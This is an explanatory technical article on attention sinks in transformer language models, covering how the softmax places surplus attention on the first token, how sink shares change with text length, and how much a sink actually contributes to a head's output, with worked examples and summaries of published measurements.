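# Attention sinks in long contexts and the false appearance that a language model's attention head has switched off

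## What are attention sinks, and what does it mean for a head to be active?

An attention sink is a token that receives far more of a language model's attention than its content warrants. It is usually the first token of the text. In many large models, most attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, put a large share of their attention on this token, even when it is only a marker with no meaning of its own. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, centers its definition on this mismatch between attention and content. A token that receives heavy attention because its content matters is not a sink.

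Attention sinks make it harder to work out what a model is doing from its attention. A head looks as if it has stopped working when its attention moves from the user's prompt to the first token. Sometimes it has, but in other cases the head still contributes to the output, or information from the prompt reaches the output by another route.

### How a head computes its output

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it produces a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. For many models, the sequence starts with a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), which stays in first position as the text grows.

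Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Every token position has its own vector (a list of numbers), which passes up through the stack. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, and after the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into next-token probabilities. A layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and usually a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream.

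From the residual stream a head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. At the position that the model is now processing, the head multiplies that position's query with the key of each available token, number by number, and adds up the products. After a fixed rescaling this gives one score per token, the attention logit. A causal mask removes all later tokens, so the tenth token can attend only to the first ten. The softmax function then turns the logits s₁, s₂, … into attention weights:

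wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … )

The attention weights are positive and always sum to one. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and a final matrix maps this sum into the residual stream.

A small example with invented numbers shows the steps. A head is processing the last word of "The cat sat", with BOS in front.

| Token | Attention logit | Exponential | Attention weight | Value vector |
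|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 4 | 54.6 | 0.83 | (0.1, 0) |
| The | 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 | (1, 0) |
| cat | 2 | 7.4 | 0.11 | (0, 2) |
| sat | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | (1, 0) |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 65.7, gives the attention weights. The head output is about (0.14, 0.22). BOS is the sink, and the other three are content tokens. The head's sink share, the fraction of its attention at this position that goes to sink tokens, is 0.83. But "cat" contributes more to the output than BOS does, because the value vector for "cat" is twenty times as long.

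### The discovery of sinks

The name "attention sink" came from a failed attempt to limit the size of a model's cache. During generation, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. This cache grows with the text, and a simple way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely tokens. When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, perplexity was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing the original first four tokens with four line breaks gave 5.60, which shows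 that these tokens mattered because of their position and hardly at all because of their meaning.

The table above shows why eviction can do so much damage. Without the BOS row, the exponentials add up to only 11.1, so every remaining weight grows about sixfold. The weight on "cat", for example, goes from 0.11 to 0.67. The head output becomes (0.33, 1.33), roughly five times as long as before, although nothing about the three words has changed. In a real model, this happens in many heads at once.

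The effect of dropping the initial tokens varies widely between models. In further tests by Xiao and colleagues, Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose from 9.6 with four initial tokens kept to 3,360 with a plain window, while Falcon-7B's rose only from 12.1 to 17.9. Xiao took the term "sink" from graph theory, where it means a node with incoming connections and no outgoing ones, according to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*.

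Two earlier papers had reported the pattern. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) found that 57% of the attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token of a sentence, and over 97% in some heads. They called this "null attention", interpreted it as a default for positions with no relevant token to attend to, and left it out of their analysis. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) reported a sink on the separator tokens that mark the ends of segments in BERT's input. BERT is an older model that processes a whole text at once, with no causal mask. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separators, although an even spread would have given each of them less than 1%.

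Delimiters can be sinks in generative models too. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) gave the model OLMo-7B two short sentences about summer and winter, and both the first token and the full stop became sinks. OLMo has no BOS token, so an ordinary word can be a sink if it comes first.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if its attention to the first token, averaged over a text, exceeded 0.3. On 64-token texts, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B and 77% of those in GPT2-XL met this threshold. The threshold is a convention, and it is fairly lenient because a head that just passes it may still give two thirds of its attention to content.

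### Why sinks form

The oldest explanation, from Xiao and colleagues, is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head has to attend to something even when nothing is relevant. Suppose that in the example no word matches the query and all three content logits are 0. If BOS has a logit of 4, it takes 95% of the attention and the words share the rest. Without BOS, each word gets a third, and the head writes an average of three irrelevant words. On this account, the model learns during training to put surplus attention on a token where it does little harm. The first token is the natural candidate because the causal mask leaves it visible from every position.

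Gu and colleagues tested the idea by training models in which a sigmoid function sets each attention weight separately, so the weights no longer have to sum to one. No sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention cannot do certain tasks without a sink. Some recent designs let a head give almost no attention to any real token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models do this by adding one learned number to each head's softmax calculation, as MIT HAN Lab describes. In such models the first token need not act as a sink.

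Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks help a model by limiting over-mixing. Attention adds to the vector at each position a weighted average of vectors from other positions. Over many layers and a long text, this averaging can make the vectors so alike that the distinctions between tokens disappear. A head that attends mostly to the sink mixes in very little. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to the representations of other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the BOS token.

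If this account is right, larger models should also have stronger sinks, because more layers mean more mixing. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave BOS an average weight above 0.8 was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Small models trained on 128-token texts formed almost no sinks, but models trained on longer texts did form them.

The Gemma test is weaker evidence than it looks. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with BOS always in front, and removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the models became much worse at prediction in general. Some of the extra spread in Gemma may therefore come from running a model on input unlike its training data. The results on model size and training length don't have this problem. The two accounts are compatible, since one explains why a head needs somewhere to put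 spare attention and the other explains why having a lot of it helps a deep model.

### Three meanings of "active"

People can mean three different things when they call a head active or inactive, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

They may mean that the head attends to content tokens, so its sink share is low. This is the easiest property to measure, and by this standard the head in the table is mostly inactive. They may mean that the head writes a large output, measured by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream. Or they may mean that removing the head changes the model's predictions. A researcher can test this by ablation, which means replacing the head's output, often with zeros, and comparing the predictions before and after.

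A head can be active by one of the three measures and inactive by another. If the value vector of "cat" were (0, 20) instead of (0, 2), the sink share would still be 0.83, but the head's output would be about eight times as long. A head can also attend only to content tokens and write almost nothing, if their value vectors are tiny. And removing a head that writes a large vector can make no difference, because later layers don't use the vector or another head duplicates it.

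Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve ways of deciding whether a head is inactive. They scored the heads of 14 models using attention weights, value vectors and head outputs, then zeroed the low-scoring heads while the models answered MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads and keep accuracy within about one percentage point of the original. For most models, the best indicator of an inactive head was the size of its output compared with other heads in its layer. Attention to the first token was a poorer indicator, and relying on it alone would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads.

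The heads were picked separately for each input, so a head called "inactive" here is inactive on a particular text and not necessarily on others. The exam also scores only one predicted token per question, so a head that is inactive for that token might still matter in a long written answer.

The meanings of "active" sometimes agree. Guo and colleagues studied one head in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B that attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia prose and to other tokens on computer code. Zeroing its output made predictions clearly worse on code and hardly changed them on prose. This is good evidence that a head can be idle on one kind of text and useful on another, but comparing two kinds of text can't show whether a head can go idle partway through a single reply.

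### Attention and attribution

An attribution is a score for how much an input token, a head or a pathway contributed to a particular output. People often use attention weights as attributions, but a weight describes only one head in one layer, and the head computes it before using the value vectors. A token's attribution must account for everything that happens between the token and the output.

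Clark and colleagues computed how strongly BERT's loss would respond to a slight change in each attention weight. From layer 5 upward, the separator tokens receive a great deal of attention, but changing that attention slightly has very little effect on the loss. This method only describes the effect of small changes, and removing the attention altogether could have a quite different effect. For example, evicting the first tokens from Llama-2's cache had a large effect.

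Information can also move between positions in several steps. By the middle layers, the vector at a given position contains information that earlier heads copied from other positions, so a head that attends to one word may be collecting information about another. Elhage and colleagues give the example of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token after it, and raises that token's probability. This works only because a head in an earlier layer has already copied information about each token to the next position. When there is no earlier occurrence, the induction head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing. It can switch between these two states within a few words without any change in its mechanism.

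Suppose a user's prompt asks for a long story about a character named Marguerite. At generated token 10, one head puts 0.6 of its attention on the prompt, mostly on the name, and 0.3 on BOS. At generated token 500, the same head puts 0.05 on the prompt and 0.9 on BOS, though the story is still about Marguerite. The attention weights at those two steps would look the same in each of four cases. The head may have stopped working permanently. The model may be predicting a name at token 10 and a comma at token 500, and the head may attend to the prompt again three tokens later. The 0.05 still on the prompt may carry a large value vector and still affect the prediction. Or the name may by now occur thirty times in the story, so that other heads can attend to it there instead of in the prompt.

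## Does the sink's share of attention grow as the text gets longer?

Length by itself makes the sink's share of attention fall, because each new token takes the same fraction of attention from the sink as from every other token. In the story about Marguerite, one head's attention to the prompt fell from 0.6 to 0.05 while its attention to BOS rose from 0.3 to 0.9. Added length alone can't cause that rise. The sink's share can rise during a long generation for other reasons, but few measurements show how often it does.

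### A formula for the sink share

Suppose that at one query position a head gives the sink a logit s₀ and gives the n other tokens the logits s₁ to sₙ. By the softmax formula,

sink share = exp(s₀) / (exp(s₀) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Let L be the logarithm of exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ), which mathematicians call the log-sum-exp of the other logits. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s₀) gives

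sink share = 1 / (1 + exp(L − s₀)) = sigmoid(s₀ − L)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and it equals one half at zero. So the sink gets half of the attention when its logit equals L, and more than half when its logit is higher. In the "The cat sat" example, the BOS logit is 4 and L is log(11.1), or about 2.4. The difference is 1.6, and sigmoid(1.6) is 0.83, the sink share in the table. The remaining 0.17 is the implicit gate, which scales what the head writes about content if the sink's value vector is close to zero.

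L, the log of the summed exponentials of all logits except the sink's, grows as the text gets longer. If n is the number of tokens other than the sink and r is the average exponential of their logits, then L = log(n) + log(r). Ten times as many tokens therefore add about 2.3 to L, if the new tokens have similar logits to the old ones. The sink's logit would have to rise by the same amount to keep its share of attention constant.

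### Dilution

Now suppose that the head also attends to a source, a token in the prompt with information that the head uses. The two attention weights have the same denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other:

sink share / source share = exp(sink logit − source logit)

For a fixed query, extra tokens lower the sink's and the source's shares of attention by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same and no attention moves from the source to the sink.

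In this example, the sink has a logit of 8, the source has a logit of 6, and the logits of all the other tokens follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The exponential of such a logit averages about 1.65, so 1,000 other tokens add about 1,650 to the softmax denominator. The sink adds 2,981 and the source adds 403.

| Other tokens | Sink share | Source share | Sink share / source share |
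|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 7.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 7.4 |

When the number of other tokens grows from 1,000 to 10,000, both shares fall to about a quarter of what they were. They fall less when the sink is stronger. With a sink logit of 12, the sink share only drops from 0.99 to 0.91 over the same range, and the source share from 0.0024 to 0.0022, so the source gets very little attention even in the shorter text.

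Dilution shrinks all the attention weights by the same factor, so it leaves the ratio between BOS and the whole prompt unchanged, as it does for BOS and a single source token. In the Marguerite example, BOS had half as much attention as the prompt at generated token 10 and 18 times as much at token 500. Dilution can't explain this 36-fold increase in the ratio, so the BOS logit must have risen by log(36), or about 3.6, relative to the log-sum-exp of the prompt's logits.

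This check treats logits as independent of distance, which is only roughly true. Most models have a position encoding that adjusts each logit according to the distance between the query and the key. ALiBi subtracts an amount proportional to that distance. As the text grows, the sink and the source get farther from the query by the same number of tokens, so their logits fall by the same amount and the ratio of their attention weights stays the same, although recent tokens gain weight relative to both. Rotary encoding, which the Llama models use, rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the ratio can change somewhat even if the content of the query stays the same.

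Other work finds the same law in the attention that content tokens receive. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves that a target token's weight in a text of N tokens is 1 / (1 + (N − 1)r), where r is the average exponential of the other tokens' logits divided by the exponential of the target's logit. If r hardly changes as N grows, the weight falls roughly as 1/N. Curves of this form fit the paper's experiments with an R² between 0.72 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit. *LaPA²* (2025), which deals with steering long generated texts, finds that attention to a fixed prefix closely follows C/(t + D), where t counts generated tokens and C and D are constants. The paper calls this fall "attention dilution". But attention to the prefix would also fall if the head's queries turned toward the sink, so the good fit doesn't prove that the growing number of tokens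 is the only cause. Telling the two apart would require measuring the sink's share at the same steps.

In a long enough text, dilution shrinks the sink's share of attention too. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof that softmax attention can't stay sharp as texts grow without limit, because the differences between a given model's logits are bounded. But the sink can keep most of the attention even in very long texts. If its logit is 15 above all the others, its share at a million tokens is still 0.77.

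### What can raise the share

The causal mask prevents newly generated text from changing the keys already in the cache, including the sink's. In an ordinary softmax model with a full cache, a rise in the sink's share of a head's attention must therefore come from the new queries, the new tokens or the position encoding.

The sink's logit depends mostly on the direction of the query. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in LLaMA3-8B is shorter than other tokens' keys, which on its own would give it a small logit, but the logit is large because the key and the queries point in similar directions. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied Llama and Qwen models and found that sink keys are nearly the same across prompts. In heads with strong sinks, the queries lie closer to the sink key than to the keys of content tokens. A query closer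 in direction to the sink key raises the sink's share of attention at any text length.

The angle between a head's query and the sink's key can change from one token to the next. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to an apostrophe when the previous token is one, and to BOS otherwise. The head's average sink share over a passage depends on how many apostrophes the passage contains, which has little to do with its length. A slow drift of the queries over hundreds of tokens, however, could produce a lasting rise in the sink's share. None of these papers tracks the angle through a long generation, so drift is a possible cause but has no direct evidence.

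A query's logit for the source can also fall while its logit for the sink stays the same. If the source logit in the worked example drops from 6 to 3 with 1,000 other tokens, the source share falls from 0.08 to 0.004, but the sink share only rises from 0.59 to 0.64, so a plot of the sink share alone would barely show the change.

#### Logits that scale with length

To counteract dilution, some models multiply their logits by a factor that grows with the length of the text. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) proposed multiplying each logit by s·log(n), where n here is the total number of tokens and s is a number that each head learns. The idea came from an experiment in which a model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for every context size up to 1,024 tokens. The multipliers grew roughly with the logarithm of the context size.

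With this scaling, the ratio of the sink's attention to the source's, which is constant under ordinary softmax, becomes n raised to the power s × (sink logit − source logit). It therefore grows with length whenever the sink has the higher logit. Suppose s is set so that scaling changes nothing in the worked example at 1,000 other tokens. At 10,000, the sink gets 0.61 of the attention, compared with 0.15 under ordinary softmax, and the source gets 0.04 instead of 0.02. Both shares are larger with scaling, but the sink's increases more, so the ratio rises from 7.4 to 14.4. At 100,000 other tokens, the sink still has 0.59 while the source is down to 0.02. A plot of these two shares would look as if the head had gradually stopped attending to the source, although its query and its unscaled logits never changed.

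That calculation assumes that a head keeps the same unscaled logits after training with the new formula, and it may not. Nakanishi measured attention to a seven-digit number hidden in an 8,000-token text, about eight times the training length, but didn't measure the sink's share. Some heads in the Scalable-Softmax model attended strongly to the number, while even the heads that attended to it most in the ordinary softmax model gave it almost no attention. Dilution may explain only part of this difference, because Nakanishi had also changed a constant in every model's position encoding without retraining, after which the ordinary model did worse even on short texts.

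Several variants of this scaling exist. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, describes two of them. One adds a learned offset and makes the strength of the scaling depend on the input. The other sets the multiplier from the query alone, without using the length. Comparing sink shares at two lengths therefore requires knowing which formula the model uses.

#### New sinks in the generated text

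The constant ratio applies to one sink and one source. If the generated text contains more sinks, the sinks' total share of attention can rise even if the query doesn't change. Sun and colleagues explain how a full stop or a line break can become a sink. In the early layers, these tokens attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token must, because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. The next feed-forward blocks then push them toward the same internal state as the first token, which gives them almost the same key.

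Suppose the prompt in the worked example has no delimiter sinks, and the model then generates 9,000 tokens of code or lists. Of these, 450 are delimiters with a logit of 5, compared with 8 for the first token. The combined share of all the sinks rises from 0.59 to 0.81, but the first token's share falls from 0.59 to 0.03 because most of the attention now goes to the delimiters.

| Case | All sinks | Source | Ratio |
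|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 other tokens, ordinary softmax | 0.59 | 0.08 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 other tokens, ordinary softmax | 0.15 | 0.02 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 other tokens, scaled logits | 0.61 | 0.04 | 14.4 |
| 10,000 other tokens, 450 of them delimiter sinks | 0.81 | 0.005 | 173 |

Here, the first token's share of attention falls steeply while the combined share of all the sinks rises, so a researcher could correctly report either a fall or a rise for the same head, depending on which sinks they count. The invented figure of 450 may be far too high for some models, because the number of delimiters that become sinks varies.

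#### Limits on what a head can see

Dilution also depends on how many tokens are in the softmax, which can be fewer than there are in the text. The streaming method of Xiao and colleagues keeps four initial tokens and a fixed number of recent ones. Once the cache is full, the text can grow to millions of tokens without diluting the sink further. If a program trims a full cache from 10,000 tokens to 1,000 and keeps the sink, the sink share in the worked example rises from 0.15 to 0.59, even though the model hasn't changed.

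In some models, certain layers can attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. The first token's share of attention in those layers drops to exactly zero when that token leaves the window. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that models with both sliding-window and full-attention layers have first-token sinks only in the full-attention layers. An average over all layers would hide this difference.

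### Measurements on longer texts

The published measurements mostly agree with dilution, but nearly all of them come from short texts, small models or averages over many positions.

Gu and colleagues computed their sink metric, the percentage of heads whose sink share is above a threshold, on 100 sequences at several lengths. It tended to fall as the texts got longer, more clearly at stricter thresholds. Fixed logits would produce the same pattern. In the worked example, the sink share drops below 0.8 at about 200 other tokens but stays above 0.3 until about 4,000. The metric also doesn't reliably reflect the size of a change. At a threshold of 0.3, it no longer includes a head that goes from 0.31 to 0.29 but still includes one that goes from 0.95 to 0.35.

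Because of this dependence, Gu and colleagues recommend comparing models at a single length, such as 64 tokens. More recent work has used only short texts. On sequences of at most 64 tokens, Peng and colleagues report a first-token sink in 94% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 96% of those in Llama 3.2 3B. We can't assume that these percentages hold at token 5,000 of a reply.

The best evidence that sinks remain strong in long texts comes from Xiao and colleagues. They ran Llama-2-7B on 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens and measured how much attention the last token gave to the first. Averaged over the heads in a layer, the first token often received more than half of the attention, except in the two bottom layers. To receive half of the attention against 4,095 other tokens, the first token must have a logit 8.3 higher than that of a token whose exponentiated logit is average for the others.

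However, this was measured at only one position, so it can't show whether the share rises or falls as the text gets longer. If a head's logits were the same at every position, a share of 0.5 at position 4,096 would imply a share of 0.98 at position 100. A measured share below 0.98 at position 100 would mean that later queries favor the sink more strongly, partly offsetting dilution. Measuring a few earlier positions in the same sequences would show which is happening in Llama-2-7B.

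Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, measured the sink at four lengths. They trained models with about one million parameters on 96-token sequences of artificial symbols. They averaged attention to the first token over all softmax layers, heads and query positions. In the plain softmax model, this average fell from 0.316 at 96 tokens to 0.126 at 768. It also fell in the three other architectures they tried, including one with a gate on the attention output.

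They also compared the average with an even share, which is what the first token would get if the head spread its attention equally over the whole text. The sink grew from about 30 times an even share to about 97 times. Rizwan and colleagues describe the fall in the raw share as mostly arithmetic and conclude that the sink gets worse with length.

But the rise in the multiple is also partly arithmetic. An even share shrinks in inverse proportion to the length, while a strong sink's share shrinks more slowly, so the multiple rises even when no logit changes. In the worked example, it rises from about 590 at 1,000 other tokens to 1,500 at 10,000. The last two columns below show what would happen to a single head with fixed logits if its average at 96 tokens matched the measured one.

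| Text length | Measured share | Measured multiple | Share with fixed logits | Multiple with fixed logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.316 | 30 | 0.316 | 30 |
| 192 | 0.239 | 46 | 0.21 | 40 |
| 384 | 0.183 | 70 | 0.13 | 50 |
| 768 | 0.126 | 97 | 0.08 | 60 |

About half of the rise in the multiple would occur even if the sink didn't change. The rest could mean that queries favor the first token more in longer texts, or it could come from averaging over unequal heads. As the text gets longer, a head with a very strong sink loses hardly any share while one with a weak sink loses most of it, so their average falls more slowly than a single head's would. The data don't distinguish between these explanations. Three training runs of the same model with different random seeds gave sink shares of 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405 at 96 tokens, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

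Averaging over query positions also hides the sink's share at the end of a text, which is what matters for generation. In the table's fixed-logit head, the sink's share averages 0.08 over a 768-token text but is only 0.02 at the last position. The average is higher because it includes the early positions, where few tokens compete with the sink for attention.

None of these studies tracks how the sink's share changes from one query position to the next in a large model. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) comes close in its design, running the same 30 texts through Qwen3 at lengths of 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens, but it records how deep in the network the sink first appears, not how much attention it gets. The sink first appeared in block 7 for 28 of the 30 texts at 64 tokens, and for all 30 at the two longer lengths, so the depth at which it forms seems to depend very little on length. Rizwan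 and colleagues have published a plan to measure Kimi K3, which has a one-million-token window, at seven lengths from 4,000 tokens upward. That would greatly extend the range of lengths, but their measure would still average over query positions.

### The length of the training texts

All of this concerns one trained model reading a longer text. Training a model on longer texts can have the opposite effect. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters, and sinks formed only when the training texts were longer than 128 tokens. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens, with the same number of tokens in every training step. Sinks became more common as the training length grew, until the trend leveled off. The models reached similar validation losses, so those without sinks predicted text about as well as the others.

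Keeping the amount of training equal was important because the effect of more training could easily have been mistaken for the effect of training on longer texts. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that doubling the training data, from 100 to 200 billion tokens, raised the percentage of heads with a sink from 46% to 63%.

Sun and colleagues also varied the maximum training length. The percentage of heads with sinks stayed stable as long as the training data still included short contexts, but collapsed when they removed those contexts. This conflicts with a simple rule that longer training texts produce stronger sinks. Both results could still be right if a model needs some long contexts and some short ones to develop sinks, and if Sun and colleagues only tried maximum lengths at which the trend had already leveled off. The models also differ in size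 by a factor of nearly sixty.

Other training conditions can matter as much as length. Rizwan and colleagues kept the architecture and the 96-token texts the same and changed only which predictions counted toward the training loss. The average sink share was 0.316 when every position counted, but fell to 0.049 when only the final answer counted, with all three training runs within 0.003 of that lower figure. The model found the hidden answer equally often in both cases. This fits the idea that a sink gives heads somewhere to put spare attention, since a model that only has to be right at one position has little need for a sink at the others.

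## What does a sink token add to a head's output?

A sink token usually adds much less to a head's output than its share of attention suggests, because its value vector has a small norm. It still adds something, though, and researchers disagree about whether that small contribution has a function.

Each token adds to the head's output its attention weight multiplied by its projected value vector, which is the value vector after the head's final matrix maps it into the residual stream. A token with 90% of the attention can therefore supply most of the head's output, almost none of it, or a vector that cancels part of what the other tokens supply.

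### Weighting attention by vector length

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring a token's contribution to the output as its attention weight times the length of its projected value vector. They applied this to BERT, using the same Wikipedia passages as Clark and colleagues. The separator tokens again had large attention weights, but they contributed little by this measure. The more attention a separator received, the shorter its value vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06.

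A head that attends to a separator collects very little from it, which explains why Clark and colleagues found that slightly changing the attention to separators hardly affects BERT's loss. Kobayashi and colleagues also tested weighted lengths on a German-to-English translation model, using sentences in which people had marked which German word each English word translates. Weighted lengths matched these alignments better than attention weights did.

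Length ignores direction, however. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and a measure based on length counts both as large contributions.

### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction to the measure. They ask how far each token's weighted vector extends along the direction of the final output:

contribution weight = attention weight × (length of projected value / length of output) × cosine

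The cosine compares the direction of the token's projected value vector with that of the output. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A head's contribution weights sum to one, like attention weights, but they can be negative. A token with a negative contribution weight shortens the output.

The example "The cat sat" shows how the three measures differ, if we treat its value vectors as already projected. The last column changes only the BOS value vector, from (0.1, 0) to (0, −0.1), which has the same length but points against "cat".

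| Token | Attention weight | Weighted length | Contribution weight | Contribution weight with BOS reversed against "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.17 | −0.51 |
| The | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| cat | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 1.37 |
| sat | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

BOS receives 83% of the attention but supplies only 17% of the output. When its value vector points against that of "cat", the output becomes 42% shorter, but the attention weights and weighted lengths stay the same, so neither would show the change.

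The contribution weight can compare a token's vector with the output of a single head or with the summed output of all the heads in a layer. By the second measure, the first token's average contribution was 0.142 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, although it received 0.708 of the attention. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.243 and 0.632. The published figures for the 3-billion and 8-billion models are identical to three decimals, which may be a copying error. Heads with strong sinks tend to output short vectors and so have little influence on a layer-wide average, which means a sink can supply nearly all of one head's output and still add little to the layer's.

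### Testing the measure

To test whether contribution weights identify the important tokens, Cunningham and Muça Cirone scored each token by its average contribution to all later positions. They then set the projected values of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and measured the change in perplexity on school mathematics problems and educational web text. They ran the test on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. If the scores are a good measure of importance, perplexity should rise a lot when the highest-scoring tokens are zeroed and only a little when the lowest-scoring ones are.

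Contribution weights did better on both counts than attention weights or weighted lengths. Direction accounted for the largest part of the improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the tokens with the lowest contribution weights also preserved question-answering accuracy at higher removal rates.

But the main test left the sinks in place. The experimenters never removed any token whose direction nearly matched that of BOS, because removing sinks does so much damage that it would have hidden the differences between measures. The results therefore support using contribution weights to measure content tokens, but they don't show whether the low scores for sinks are right.

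Cunningham and Muça Cirone also ran a test in which sinks could be removed. Removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the highest contribution weights caused a more gradual decline. They take this as evidence against attention weights, because they say these rank meaningless tokens as the most important. By the test's criterion, however, attention weights ranked the sinks correctly, since zeroing the sinks' values did the most damage. Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, also deteriorated early when the lowest-scoring tokens were removed, because most of the measures gave some of its sinks low scores.

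The collapse could happen even if other tokens don't depend on the sink's value vector. The first token can attend only to itself, so zeroing its value in the lowest layers also changes its own residual stream and may stop it from becoming a sink. In that case, the damage would come from attention moving to other tokens, as it does when a program evicts the first tokens from the cache.

The R² values below come from a regression on Llama-3.1-8B. Each is the fraction of the variance in contribution weights that a factor or product of factors explains.

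| Factors | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention × relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

Attention alone explains about 8% of the variance in the first token's contribution, compared with 45% for other tokens. The best predictor for the first token doesn't include attention at all, so the sink share is a poor guide to how much the sink contributes. Attention still affects the contribution, because the contribution is exactly the product of attention and two other factors, and those two involve the output, which itself depends on the attention weights.

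### Evidence that sinks are nearly empty

The value vectors of sink tokens are short in many language models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured them in five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. The first token's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary one in the same head. Gu and colleagues had found the same pattern in LLaMA3-8B.

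The sink token's value vector shrinks during training. In a small transformer that Guo and colleagues trained on an artificial task, the first token's logit kept rising and its value vector kept shrinking long after the model had almost learned the task. They call this shrinking "value-state drain".

A short value vector is also a mathematical requirement for any head that attends strongly to one token and writes almost nothing. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove an upper limit on its length. If the sink has at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output is no longer than δ, and the longest value vector has length V, then

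length of the sink's value ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

For example, if the sink gets 95% of the attention, the longest value vector has length 1, and the output is at most 0.02 long, then the sink's value vector can be at most about 0.07 long. The other tokens share only 5% of the attention, so they couldn't cancel enough of a longer vector to keep the output that short.

To test whether a sink needs a nonzero value, Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters in which each head had an extra learned key with its value fixed at zero. The sinks moved to this key in 73% of the heads and disappeared from the first token. Validation loss was 3.72, versus 3.73 for the ordinary model. When the extra value was instead fixed at a length of 20, only 1.5% of the heads used the key as a sink, and sinks returned to the first token. So training favors sinks that add little to a head's output.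 But these models learned their other weights with the zero value in place, so the result doesn't show that setting a sink's value to zero in an already trained model would be harmless.

### Setting the sink's value to zero

In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) treat the sink as an implicit gate and assume that the first token's value is close to zero. If so, zeroing that value should change nothing. They tested this in two trained models, first in all heads and then only in heads where the average sink share exceeded 0.75.

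| Model and measure | No change | All heads zeroed | Only high-sink heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, average of nine benchmarks | 70.36 | 64.10 | 70.38 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 75.42 | 50.27 | 75.46 |
| Qwen3-14B, average of nine benchmarks | 66.91 | 65.90 | 67.09 |
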